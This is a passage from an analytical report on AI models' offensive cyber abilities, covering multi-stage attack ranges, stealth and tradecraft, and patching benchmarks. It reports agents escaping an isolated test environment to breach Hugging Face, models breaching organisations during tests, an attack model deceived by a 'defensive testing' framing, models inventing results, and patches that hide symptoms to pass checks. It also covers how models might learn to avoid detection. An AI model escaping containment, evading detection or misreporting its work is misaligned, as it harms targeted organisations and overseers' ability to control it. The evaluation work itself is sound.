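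In Booz Allen's results, 18 models faced the same network and their scores ranged from 9 to 86, which shows that skill can matter a great deal when the architecture stays the same. But Mythos found a way through this network, and a better-segmented one might have stopped every model at the same point.

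## Multi-stage network operations

An intruder has to complete reconnaissance, initial access, privilege escalation and lateral movement in one continuous attack, and failure at any of them can stop it. Models used to be clearly worse at such chains than at single steps. In April 2025, Hack The Box ran a hacking contest between AI systems and 403 human teams. Help Net Security's *HTB AI Range benchmarks the safety and limits of autonomous security agents* (2025) reports that the AI teams solved 19 of the 20 easy, one-step challenges, about as well as the humans did, but that the humans far outperformed the AI teams on the final multi-step challenges. This is Hack The Box's own account, given when it launched a product for testing AI agents.

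### Why a chain is harder than its links

Small error rates compound across stages. At Calder Freight, someone with a 90% chance of succeeding at each of five stages has only a 59% chance of completing all five.

Memory is another difficulty because a long intrusion produces more text than a model can take in at once. Summaries replace earlier work, as in the runs McFadyen and colleagues analysed, and can lose details that seemed unimportant. The Calder intruder might see an unfamiliar account name on the web server in the first hour and learn only on the fourth machine what that account can open.

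The intruder also has to know when to give up on an approach. A programmer can see from a failing unit test that the code is wrong, but a service that rejects a login may be secure or may just need a password from a machine the intruder hasn't reached. On smaller tasks, models have given up too early on exploitable flaws in ExploitGym and persisted too long in Wiz's investigation, making 500 tool calls on the wrong directories. In a multi-stage operation, time wasted on one step leaves less for the rest.

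The simplest way to calculate the effect of errors is to assume that a chain has n steps, that each succeeds with the same probability p, and that no step affects another:

chance of completing the chain = pⁿ

The Last Ones has 32 steps, so the reliability needed at each step is the 32nd root of the completion rate:

| Runs completed | Reliability needed per step |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 93.1% |
| 3 in 10 | 96.3% |
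| 6 in 10 | 98.4% |
| 9 in 10 | 99.7% |

A model needs only about two percentage points more reliability per step to go from completing 3 runs in 10 to completing 6. Gradual progress on single steps can therefore look like a sudden jump on a cyber range. At 85% reliability per step, a model would complete fewer than 1% of its runs, and at 99% it would complete 72%.

These figures wrongly assume that the steps are equally hard and independent. A model that always completed 31 of them and had a 30% chance of completing the other would also finish 3 runs in 10. Earlier steps also affect later ones, because a password missed on the first machine may be needed on the tenth, and a good early map of the network helps with every later step.

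A failed attempt also seldom ends a run. If each attempt at a step has a 50% chance of success and the model can make five independent attempts, it will get past that step 97% of the time and complete all 32 steps in about 36% of runs. A model that fails half of its attempts can therefore still cross a network, as long as it notices its failures and can try again.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

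In The Last Ones, a model starts with access to an undefended network and works from Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes with hacking tools, with up to 100 million tokens per run. These are the results that AISI, alone or with CAISI, published between April and July 2026:

| Model | Published | Average steps completed (of 32) | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April | 16 | 0 of 10 |
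| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | April | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | May | – | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | May | – | 3 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | July | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| GLM-5.2 | July | 11 | – |

AISI reported in April that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 was the second, and that AISI took this as a sign that the gains were not limited to one model family.

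Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate between about 7% and 65%. The later version of Mythos Preview succeeded six times rather than three, but this could also be luck. If two versions were equally good and had nine successes between them, their counts would differ by at least three about 37% of the time.

AISI's other range at the time, Cooling Tower, provides better evidence that the later version had improved. It simulates an attack on *operational technology*, the computers that control industrial equipment. The first version of Mythos Preview failed to complete it, but in May AISI reported that the later version had done so in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. The first version got stuck in the ordinary office-computing sections, so its failure revealed little about its ability to attack industrial systems. Tests of whole chains generally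 have this drawback, because a model that can't get past one step can't show what it could do at the next.

The average numbers of steps completed in The Last Ones also suggest that failures were concentrated towards the end of the range. If all steps were equally hard and a run ended at its first failed step, a model that completed 3 runs in 10 would average about 18 steps, and one that completed 1 in 10 would average about 12. Mythos Preview completed 3 in 10 and averaged 22 steps, while Kimi K3 completed 1 in 10 and averaged 17. The later steps may be harder, or the models may have been losing track of earlier findings or running out of tokens.

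### Kimi K3 and the other open models

Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download and run it. NIST published the joint assessment by AISI and CAISI on 23 July 2026. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the testers disabled the system-level safeguards of the American models in the comparison, while Kimi K3's safeguards did not block its attacks.

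The leading American models averaged 28.5 steps on The Last Ones, compared with 17 for Kimi K3. By then, four publicly available closed models had completed the range, and the strongest did so in six or seven of ten attempts. Kimi K3 completed it once, which shows that an open model could carry out the whole attack, but not reliably.

Crossing this network apparently doesn't require the most advanced exploitation skills. In the same assessment, Kimi K3 failed to use any of the 41 browser flaws in ExploitBench to run its own code, while the leading American models did so with 20. Testing a model's exploitation skills is therefore a poor substitute for testing it on a network.

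A model's results on one network are also a poor guide to its results on another. GLM-5.2 did much worse than Kimi K3 on The Last Ones, but in Booz Allen's test GLM-5.2 gained control of the domain, while Kimi K3 got only as far as lateral movement.

### CyScenarioBench

Irregular's CyScenarioBench has ten scenarios, so its results depend less on the design of a single network. In each scenario, a model has to plan and carry out a long attack and recover when steps fail. In September 2026, Irregular reported an average success rate of 59% for GPT-6 Astra, up from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once, including one that no earlier OpenAI model had solved.

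Accumulated errors could produce the gap between Sol's 27% and its 94% on Irregular's self-contained network tasks, so the gap alone doesn't show that Sol is bad at planning. A chain of 21 independent steps, each with a 94% chance of success, would succeed 27% of the time.

Small error rates per step could explain Astra's failures on the scenarios, even though it scored 100% on the self-contained tasks. The test has too few tasks to distinguish a true success rate of 100% from one of 97.5%, and 97.5% per step would give a 59% chance of completing 21 steps. The scenarios may have more or fewer than 21 steps, and some of the steps are probably harder than the self-contained tasks. The calculation shows only that a model can do much worse on chains of steps than on single steps without being particularly weak at planning.

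Astra's failure rate on CyScenarioBench was about 44% lower than Sol's, a larger relative drop than in OpenAI's results for Terminal-Bench or DeepSWE. The ability to carry out long attacks therefore improved at least as much as coding ability between these two models, though Irregular and OpenAI did not match the difficulty of their tests.

### Zero Energy

Completing The Last Ones shows only that a model can cross a weakly defended network along a route that AISI built into it. AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the security design. AISI did not build in a route to the target, and it predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

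The range simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. Help Net Security describes three separate Active Directory *forests* (groups of domains under common administration) for the company's corporate, management and research systems. Administrators use a dedicated workstation for their most sensitive work, which keeps their passwords off ordinary machines. The network signs or encrypts internal traffic so an intruder can't easily alter or read it, and its machines run protective software.

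Each model started on a Kali Linux machine that was connected to the network but had no login for any of the domains. AISI told it to recover the password hash of the main administrator account in the research domain and gave it no hints. A *hash* is a scrambled form of a password. Windows can accept this kind of hash in place of the password, so anyone who has it can control the domain's Windows systems.

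AISI published the results on 1 December 2026:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. The runs by GPT-6.2 Astra took place between 10 and 13 November and used a version that OpenAI had not yet released, as Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The model's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Its median run used 73.1 million tokens, fewer than AISI allowed on The Last Ones, so an unusually large budget can't explain its success.

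GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs on this range, so we can be 95% confident that its true success rate is above about 78%. At a rate of 78%, the chance of 12 successes in 12 runs is about 5% (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05). The same calculation gives a lower bound of about 76% for GPT-6 Astra's 11 completed runs, or 66% if its interrupted run counts as a failure.

These limits apply to Zero Energy as AISI ran it. All 12 runs took place on the same network, so they are much weaker evidence of how many other hardened networks the model could break into.

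The large difference between Sol and the two Astra models may reflect a moderate gain in reliability that compounded over a long attack. Alternatively, Sol may never have thought of something the attack required. This second explanation is plausible because both Astra models did more than apply known techniques. They formed hypotheses about the hardened services, ran experiments to test them and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do on its earlier ranges.

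### How far Zero Energy resembles a real network

The test differed from a real attack in many ways. Some of the differences helped the models and others held them back:

| Condition | Likely effect on the models' success |
|---|---|
| AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards | Higher than with the public versions |
| No security team and no human or AI incident response | Higher, because nobody reacted to suspicious activity |
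| Some of Windows' protections for stored credentials were off | Higher, if the models stole credentials from memory |
| Security updates dated from before September 2026 | Higher, if the models used a flaw that a later update fixed |
| A router error exposed internal systems | Higher, because the models did not have to break in from outside |
| The goal was a single password hash | Higher than if they also had to find and remove data |
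| Small network with no cloud identity services, real users or accumulated old systems | Unclear: less to search, but also fewer careless mistakes to exploit |
| No internet access | Lower, because the models couldn't look up information or download tools |
| No human guidance, and room for a better harness and a larger budget | Lower than the models' best |

AISI turned off the Windows protections because they did not work well with *nested virtualisation* (running one simulated machine inside another). The protections included Credential Guard, which isolates login secrets so that an intruder who controls a machine can't simply read them from its memory. Turning it off may have made lateral movement easier.

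The router error matters most for interpreting the result. AISI intended models to compromise the company's externally reachable machines first. The error let a model make its connections appear to come from inside the network, and so reach protected services and *domain controllers*, the servers that manage logins, directly from its starting machine. AISI's review had missed the fault, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*.

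Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI describes the models' actual starting point as "assumed compromise", although they still had no login credentials. The test therefore shows what the models could do once inside the network, but not whether they would have got in by the intended route. Real networks have misconfigured routers too, but a company with a properly configured router would have been harder to attack.

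The error weakens the comparison with The Last Ones less, because models start that range with network access too. Zero Energy was still much harder to cross. Diario TI, citing a summary by Madrobot, reports that the NCSC's design review found no complete route to the target.

The error also affects how the two models' danger should be rated under OpenAI's own framework. One way for a model to reach the framework's "Critical" level is to devise and carry out new attack strategies from start to finish against hardened targets, given only a high-level goal. Constantin reports that, according to AISI, the results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet this level. The goal was high-level and some of the tactics were new, but the models did not have to break in from outside, so the test is weaker evidence that they could carry out the whole attack.

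Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned against treating the results as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. Haigh thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own. Both views are reasonable, because a model that would fail against a well-run company with a security team could still succeed against a neglected, unmonitored network.

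### Has the lag closed on undefended networks?

Long coding tasks are also chains of steps, and models fail them more often as they get longer. Poor results on multi-step attacks in 2025 therefore don't by themselves show that hacking ability lagged behind coding ability, since models at that time could not reliably complete coding tasks as long as The Last Ones either.

It is fairer to compare attacks with coding tasks of similar length. METR put Claude Mythos Preview's 50% time horizon for software at 16 hours or more, and the later version that AISI tested completed the 20-hour range in 6 of 10 runs. These figures show no lag. The comparison is rough, because AISI estimated the 20 hours, the range is a single task, and the model's true coding horizon may be far above 16 hours. If it were 100 hours, there could still be a substantial lag.

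The later results make a large lag less likely. Between Sol and Astra, success on CyScenarioBench improved at least as much as coding did, and both Astra models solved a range much harder than The Last Ones in every completed run. The strongest closed models probably no longer lag on small, undefended networks, at least when the attack starts from inside the network.

This is less clear for open models. Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts, well below the strongest models, but it may also have been weaker at coding, so the difference doesn't measure how far its skill at network operations lags behind its coding. Haigh expects open models with cyber abilities comparable to Astra's during 2027, based on AISI's estimate that open models trail the leading models by four to six months.

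It is also uncertain whether the lag has closed for attacks that start outside the network, since only Claude Mythos completed one in Booz Allen's test. AISI plans to isolate the next version of Zero Energy more strongly and to test models from both inside and outside the network, which would measure the ability to break in separately from the ability to move through the network afterwards.

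## Avoiding detection and other operational tradecraft

No security team was on duty when the two Astra models took over Zero Energy, so their success doesn't show whether they had the operational tradecraft to finish the attack with analysts looking for them. There is a plausible argument that models' tradecraft should lag further behind their coding ability than other subskills do. Some test results fit this argument, but few tests have given models a reason to avoid detection.

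### What tradecraft asks of an intruder

Suppose the intruder at Calder Freight has a stolen password and a list of 40 machines. Trying the password on all of them would quickly show where it works, but it would also produce dozens of failed logins within a minute, and Calder's one security analyst might ask why. A careful intruder therefore needs to know which actions set off an alert and which only leave a record that nobody reads. That depends on which monitoring software Calder has bought and how its staff have set it up.

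With that knowledge, the intruder can choose the quieter of two actions that would achieve the same thing. The intruder also has to pace actions, since one that looks ordinary once may look suspicious 20 times in an hour. Another skill is avoiding decoys. A *honeypot* is a machine or service that defenders set up only to attract attackers. No employee has a reason to use it, so any contact is a warning. The intruder also has to know when to stop, because taking over the print server after copying the customer database adds risk for no benefit.

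Programmers rarely need to think this way. Someone who runs a failing test 50 times loses a few minutes, and trying things to see what happens is often the fastest way to fix a bug. In an intrusion, every attempt is another chance for someone to notice. If each action has the same small chance q of leading to discovery, and no action affects another, then after n actions:

chance of remaining unnoticed = (1 − q)ⁿ

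If each action has an independent 1% chance of being detected, an intruder who takes 100 actions remains unnoticed 37% of the time, and one who takes 500 actions less than 1% of the time. Real actions differ greatly in how visible they are, but a habit of trial and error that does little harm in coding could ruin an intrusion.

### The argument from training data

Models learn to code partly from vast amounts of public code. That code consists mostly of finished programs and seldom shows how anyone conducted an intrusion. People who conduct intrusions, whether for governments or criminal gangs, keep their methods private. When they hide successfully, nobody notices, so a model has no signal to learn from. If all of this is right, training on more code would make models better at writing exploits but barely change their tradecraft.

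The NCSC has treated training data as a limit on attackers for some time. In its assessment of the threat to 2025, it expected that only groups with good training data, among other resources, would manage the more sophisticated uses of AI. In its later assessment, to 2027, it again expected only highly capable states with the necessary money, data and expertise to realise the full potential of AI in advanced operations. Both judgements concern advanced operations in general, of which stealth is only one part.

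The claim about public records is fair for code, but models also learn from other text, and some of it deals directly with how intrusions unfold:

| Material | What a model could learn from it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | What a real intruder did, in order, and what gave the intruder away | Intruders whom nobody caught |
| Write-ups by red teams (professionals hired to attack a client as a real adversary would) | Why an operator chose one action over another | Client details and, often, the failed attempts |
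| Published detection rules | What monitoring software looks for | How a given company has set up its software, and whether anyone reads the alerts |
| Simulated networks | Practice, with consequences for mistakes | Real employees and real analysts |

Detection rules are probably the most useful of these for an attacker, because they specify what defenders look for. Incident reports are biased because they cover only discovered intrusions. A model can learn from them which mistakes to avoid, but they contain few examples of intrusions that went well.

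In Google DeepMind's early 2025 tests, operational security was Gemini 2.0 Flash's best category, which suggests that models learn some tradecraft from their training data. The format of the tasks may have raised the score, but a model with no relevant training data should have scored low.

Operators mostly keep their methods private, but an attacker who uses a commercial model sends every instruction to the company that runs it. Anthropic could describe the campaign it disclosed in November 2025 from reconnaissance to the sorting of stolen data because the attackers had used its coding agent. An AI developer may therefore hold detailed records of real operations, though it is unclear whether any developer trains models on them.

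There is also evidence that scarce training data may not hold a subskill back for long. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), an article by two University of Surrey academics, says the NCSC reported in March 2026 that models did much worse in phases of an attack for which they had little training data, such as reverse engineering. By September, reverse engineering was improving faster than coding in OpenAI's models, so if scarce data was the problem in March, it did not last.

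However, a program can check whether a model has worked out the logic of a binary, so a developer can compile any number of programs, have the model reverse engineer them and reward correct answers. The lack of a similar success signal for stealth is therefore the most important part of the argument.

An intruder in a real network who sees no response can't tell whether nobody has noticed or an analyst is watching to see what they do next. In a simulated network, the designers also control the defenders, so they can count the alerts and give a lower reward to runs that trigger many. Training of this general kind has already worked for privilege escalation, even with a very small model.

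Stealth would be harder to train because the simulation needs a competent defender. A simulated analyst notices only what its designers anticipated, so a model would learn to exploit gaps that may not exist elsewhere. A network without real employees also has little ordinary activity, so a model can't learn what normal activity looks like. Makers of commercial monitoring products keep many of their detection methods private and change them. These are good reasons to expect slow progress in tradecraft, but they are problems of cost and realism that a determined developer could reduce.

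### Why Irregular's evasion scores barely moved

Irregular's Atomic Challenges provide the best-known sign of a lag, because GPT-6 Astra's evasion score of 52% was barely above GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%.

Irregular describes the challenges as well-scoped tasks and does not define evasion any further. In a well-scoped task, the model probably has to get past a particular defence, because a self-contained exercise leaves little room for pacing or deciding when to stop. If so, the score measures a narrow kind of evasion and reveals little about the wider judgement that tradecraft requires.

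Irregular also doesn't explain why the score stayed flat, but its figures show that Astra never solved two of the evasion tasks. There must be at least five such tasks, because failing two of four would have capped Astra's average at 50%, and it scored 52%. If there are seven, the two unsolved tasks account for 29 of the 48 percentage points that Astra missed, and it succeeded about 73% of the time on the other five. Much of the shortfall could therefore come from two tasks that need something the model lacks, and the rest from inconsistency.

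It is less clear what the model lacks. It may not know enough about the defences in those tasks, or it may get no sign of what triggered them and so can't tell what to correct. The second explanation fits the training-data argument well, since the skills with clear success checks improved and evasion did not. But the defences in the two tasks could also be very strong, or the model may have declined to help someone hide, which would produce a score of zero even if it had the skill. With so few tasks, the flat score justifies building a larger evasion test but is a weak basis for estimating how far evasion lags.

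### AgentCyberRange with defenders

AgentCyberRange's network track is more informative about tradecraft because some of its networks have active defenses. Liu and colleagues list evasion among the techniques needed in four of the eight ranges. Some ranges run software that blocks common attack code. In others, an AI defender reacts to suspicious activity such as repeated failed logins. Some also contain honeypots.

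The models coped well with the blocking software. When antivirus software deleted a malicious file a model had placed on a captured server, the model could alter the file and soon regain access. Liu and colleagues conclude that defences that only recognise known malicious files are often too weak to stop such an attacker. But the models also repeatedly set off honeypots and left warnings in the logs that could have exposed the whole attack to a human defender.

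Feedback may explain the difference. A model can see at once that its file is gone and try again, but it can't see a log entry on another machine. Models had the same trouble with blind SQL injection and with browser flaws that don't cause a crash. If so, models are good at evading defences that visibly block them but struggle with those that only log their activity.

The task gave the models little reason to be quiet, though. A cautious intruder at Calder would leave most machines alone, but AgentCyberRange scores a model by how many it captures. A loud run therefore scores the same as a quiet one that captures as many machines, unless a defender steps in. With limited steps and time, being noisy may have been the sensible way to score well.

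That excuse is weaker for the honeypots. Decoys waste time even if nobody is watching, so the models had a reason to avoid them whatever their instructions were. Their failure to do so resembles their wider habit of spending steps on machines with no exploitable flaw, and it is better evidence of poor judgement than the warnings in the logs. GPT-5.5 did show better judgement at the start of one range, where it examined the exposed services and set aside several that led nowhere, including an empty data store, before choosing the one that let it in.

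These results are from June 2026, and the best model tested was GPT-5.5. Astra may do better, but its evasion score in Irregular's test gives no particular reason to expect that.

### The NCSC's views in March and December 2026

According to Woodward and Rogoyski's summary of the NCSC's March 2026 view, the best public AI models had gone in 18 months from making almost no progress in a simulated attack on a company to completing more than half of it, with a full attempt costing about £65. But their attacks tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. Models also struggled to manage several processes at once, which an intruder must do to keep track of what each action has revealed.

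This was a change from the NCSC's assessment of the threat to 2025, in which it predicted that AI would almost certainly make reconnaissance and the deception of employees harder to detect. Both views can be right if people use AI for careful preparation and models working alone are noisy, but only the second point matters for an autonomous attack.

The March view describes how noisily models behaved, which may differ from how quietly they could have behaved, because AISI's ranges at the time did not penalise noise.

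By December, the NCSC's position was more cautious than the March claim that AI attacks are easy to detect. In the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), quoted by Infosecurity Magazine, Peter Haigh said only that nobody had tested whether a model could evade a capable security team. He also told organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date, Help Net Security reports.

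In its practical advice, the NCSC still assumes that defenders can spot AI attackers. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* describes guidance from 24 November on autonomous offensive frameworks, which are sets of AI agents that probe systems for weaknesses. Legitimate testers developed these tools, and criminals have adopted them. The NCSC advises organisations to keep thorough logs so that staff can learn to recognise such attacks, and to remove from error messages anything an agent could use to plan its next move.

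It also recommends tripwires, which are files or credentials placed where no legitimate user would go. A tripwire gives early warning and uses up an agent's time and limited attempts. Tripwires target the same weakness that Liu and colleagues observed with honeypots. The recommendation doesn't prove that current agents still have this weakness, but tripwires take little to set up and would also be useful against a careless human.

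### How two real attacks came to light

In September 2025, Anthropic detected the first large hacking campaign run mostly by an AI system, which used Anthropic's own model. The company disclosed the campaign that November and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group had built a framework around Anthropic's coding agent and delegated an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work to it. The campaign targeted about 30 organisations, and a small number of the intrusions succeeded.

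Anthropic could watch the attackers use its service, so its discovery is weak evidence of how visible the intrusions were to the targets. An attacker who runs an open model on private hardware would avoid this kind of detection. The NCSC's November guidance describes criminals doing something similar by combining offensive frameworks with open models or with access bought from illegal resellers.

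The attackers had also misled the model by presenting the work as defensive security testing. A tester with the owner's permission often has no need to hide, so the model may have had no reason to hide either. The campaign is therefore a poor test of how stealthy that model could have been.

It did expose a different weakness in tradecraft. The model overstated its findings and sometimes invented results, so people had to check its work. Woodward and Rogoyski treat this as a remaining obstacle to fully autonomous operations. False successes can make an intruder easier to detect, because one who wrongly believes that a password works will keep using it, and each failed attempt adds to the logs. An intruder who is wrong about what they have already obtained will also find it hard to know when to stop. However, there is no indication that the invented results led to the campaign's discovery.

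In the second case, in July 2026, OpenAI was testing several of its models with reduced safeguards in what it believed was an isolated environment. The models escaped and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

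The target knew of the intrusion within days, which fits the view that AI attacks are noisy. But OpenAI took a week to connect the attack with its agents, which is evidence against that view because OpenAI ran the agents and was best placed to see what they were doing. The dates don't show what gave the agents away. The test also involved about 1,200 agents, so the case is a poor guide to how visible a single agent would be.

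Other incidents suggest that discovery can take much longer. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses 'likely' to be breached, warns AI minister* reports that OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Some of the activity may have been too minor to investigate, and some of the organisations may have already noticed it, but it would be surprising if all of them had known before being notified.

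Real cases also have the same bias as incident reports, because the public hears only about attacks that somebody noticed. These cases can show that AI attackers sometimes get caught, but not how often they go undetected.

### Do AI attackers need stealth?

In most of these tests, the models faced no active opponent and had no instruction to avoid detection. AISI acknowledged in May that its results did not show how models would perform against defended company networks (Help Net Security, *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, 2026). Models that are noisy by default might become much quieter if they were told to avoid detection or given a harness that makes them consider what each action reveals. Until evaluators test the same model with and without such help, they can't tell whether it lacks the skill or just had no reason to use it.

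A lag in stealth would also matter less if attackers could succeed without it. An intruder needs to reach the objective before defenders respond, either by delaying the first alert or by working faster after it. An official from the British intelligence agency GCHQ told BCS, the UK's professional body for computing, that AI lets attackers "move faster, not necessarily smarter".

GPT-5.5's runs on AgentCyberRange's networks lasted 85 minutes on average, and GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours. A security team that is staffed around the clock could respond within those times, but a company whose staff read alerts only on weekdays could lose its whole network between Friday evening and Monday morning, even if the first alert came within minutes.

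Recent attacks support this. The NCSC has recorded several incidents since September 2026 in which attackers used autonomous testing tools to break into organisations and disrupt their work, according to UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*, which relays a report by TechCrunch. The main change the NCSC saw was speed. The attackers relied on simple weaknesses, and the tools often ran quickly through lists of weak passwords. Some of the intrusions succeeded even though this method is very noisy.

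In ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*, Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, says automated defence might struggle to keep up with attackers unless defenders change their approach. He argues that attackers can automate freely, whereas a defender who lets an AI system shut down machines or block accounts risks disrupting the business. Setting up a team to monitor a network is also slow and often expensive. After the summer's incidents, Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, warned AI developers that relying only on detection after the fact would not be enough.

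Low costs also favour noisy attacks. If an attempt costs £65, as in the NCSC's March figures, and defenders stop 99 attempts out of 100, each success costs only £6,500. A criminal gang can accept those odds, particularly if it will reveal itself anyway by demanding a ransom.

Speed is much less useful to a group that wants to stay in a network for months and read its owner's correspondence. The group has to remain unnoticed after it gets in, and a noisy attempt may lead the target to fix the flaw that the attempt exploited. Any lag in tradecraft would therefore limit long-term espionage more than quick theft or extortion.

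## Writing patches compared with writing exploits

Patching a flaw is the security task closest to ordinary software engineering, because a programmer starts with a description of a fault and changes the code to remove it. If models lag at attacking because attacks differ from everyday coding, they should be better at patching flaws than at exploiting them. The coding agents of 2025 seemed to be much better at patching, but stricter checks and results from newer models have cast doubt on that difference.

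### What makes a patch correct

Suppose an intruder broke into Calder Freight's tracking site by hiding a database command in a parcel number. A programmer could block that exact command, but the intruder could then rephrase it. Turning off parcel searches would stop every such attack but make the site useless. A correct patch changes how the site builds its queries so that the database never treats a parcel number as a command, and customers can still search for parcels as before.

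A patch is harder to verify than an exploit, because one successful run shows that an exploit works, while a patch has to hold for every possible input and no set of tests covers them all. Evaluators usually replay the original attack, run the project's own tests and sometimes try many variations with a fuzzer. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) warns that a patch can pass all these checks while the flaw remains reachable by another route. Expert review is usually reliable, but it is too slow for the current backlog of bugs.

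Studies also differ in what they count as a correct patch. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) audits 33 studies and reports that a score may mean that a patch passed a few selected tests, passed a broader set, matched a reference program on generated inputs or satisfied a human judge.

*PatchBench* (Shen, Li et al., 2026) describes an AI agent's faulty patch for mruby, a compact version of the Ruby programming language. When a program passes 15 or more values to a function, mruby's compiler is supposed to pack them into a list. Because of a wrong constant, it sometimes left 15 values unpacked. The part of mruby that runs the program then treated an ordinary value as a list and read memory it should not have.

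The developers corrected the constant, whereas the agent added a check at the point of the crash that the value was a list. This stopped the reported crash, but similar operations could still read the wrong memory. If the first value was a list, the program continued with the wrong data without warning.

### BountyBench and the lead of 2025

*BountyBench* tests three skills on the same 40 flaws from 25 real systems. In Detect, an agent gets the code and a running copy of the system and must find and demonstrate a flaw. In Exploit, it gets the bounty report and must make a specified attack work. In Patch, it gets details of the flaw and must change the code so that a prepared exploit fails while checks of the code and the server still pass. The table shows the share of flaws on which each agent succeeded within three attempts.

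| Model | Harness | Detect | Exploit | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, high effort | Codex | 12.5% | 47.5% | 90.0% |
| o4-mini | Codex | 5.0% | 32.5% | 90.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Code | 5.0% | 57.5% | 87.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Plain command line | 5.0% | 67.5% | 60.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | Plain command line | 0.0% | 55.0% | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Plain command line | 2.5% | 37.5% | 50.0% |
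| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Plain command line | 2.5% | 40.0% | 45.0% |
| o3, high effort | Plain command line | 0.0% | 37.5% | 35.0% |

In the coding harnesses, agents patched flaws 30 to 57.5 percentage points more often than they exploited them. With only a command line, the gap ranged from 12.5 points in favour of patching to 7.5 points in favour of exploitation. OpenAI's o3 patched 36 of the 40 flaws when it ran in Codex and 14 without it, so the harness accounted for much of the lead. Codex and Claude Code have special tools for reading and editing files, which help more with changing a program than with attacking one. Refusals may also have widened the lead, since the two Codex agents refused 11% to 14% of the time.

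Some of the patches were also very small. One flaw let a user delete another organisation's project, and a successful patch added a single condition to one line of code.

Finding a flaw was far harder than exploiting or patching it. No agent found more than five of the 40 flaws. EVMBench tests the same three skills on smart contracts (programs that hold and transfer money on a blockchain). Its creators also concluded that discovery was the main bottleneck, according to *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026).

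### The AI Cyber Challenge

The final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, in August 2025, tested finding and patching together. Seven teams' systems worked for about 143 hours without human help on open-source projects with flaws planted by the organisers. According to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, the teams together found 54 of 70 planted flaws and patched 43, and a patch took 45 minutes on average. The percentages on DARPA's results page, 86% found and 68% patched, match these counts if the total is 63, the number of planted flaws in the scored challenges.

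The teams patched about 80% as many planted flaws as they found, so at least one team could usually write an acceptable patch for a known flaw. The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. The organisers first counted 18, six in C programs and 12 in Java programs, and all 11 patches for them were in Java. ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care* adds that maintainers had found and patched one of the six C flaws in parallel.

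DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per successful task. A task could be a patch, a demonstration of a flaw, an assessment of someone else's bug report or a set of linked findings, so the figure is a poor guide to the cost of a patch.

*SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a systematic study of the final, examined how many patches were correct. The organisers had tested each patch against every team's crashing inputs, including inputs the patch's author might never have seen. Team Atlanta, the winner, had 83.8% of its patches accepted, and Trail of Bits had 79.2%. Two other teams had only 31.7% and 23.3% accepted, mostly because of bursts of bad submissions on one or two challenges. Shellphish reached 100%, probably in part because its system fuzzed each patched program for five minutes before submitting the patch.

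### What stricter checks reject

Zhang and colleagues also ran two simpler agents on the 63 planted flaws and gave them an input that triggered each one. Both used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one in Claude Code and the other in MultiRetrieval, a minimal patching harness. Claude Code wrote patches for 53 flaws that stopped the crash and passed the functional tests. After two experts independently reviewed the patches, only 33 flaws still had a correct one, which lowered Claude Code's success rate from 84% to 52%.

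Some of the rejected patches hid the symptom, for example by limiting how often a loop could run when the fault was that the loop never ended. Others fixed one path to the flaw and left another open. One patch stopped a crash in an image library but produced the wrong colours at the edges, which the tests did not check. Another introduced a memory leak.

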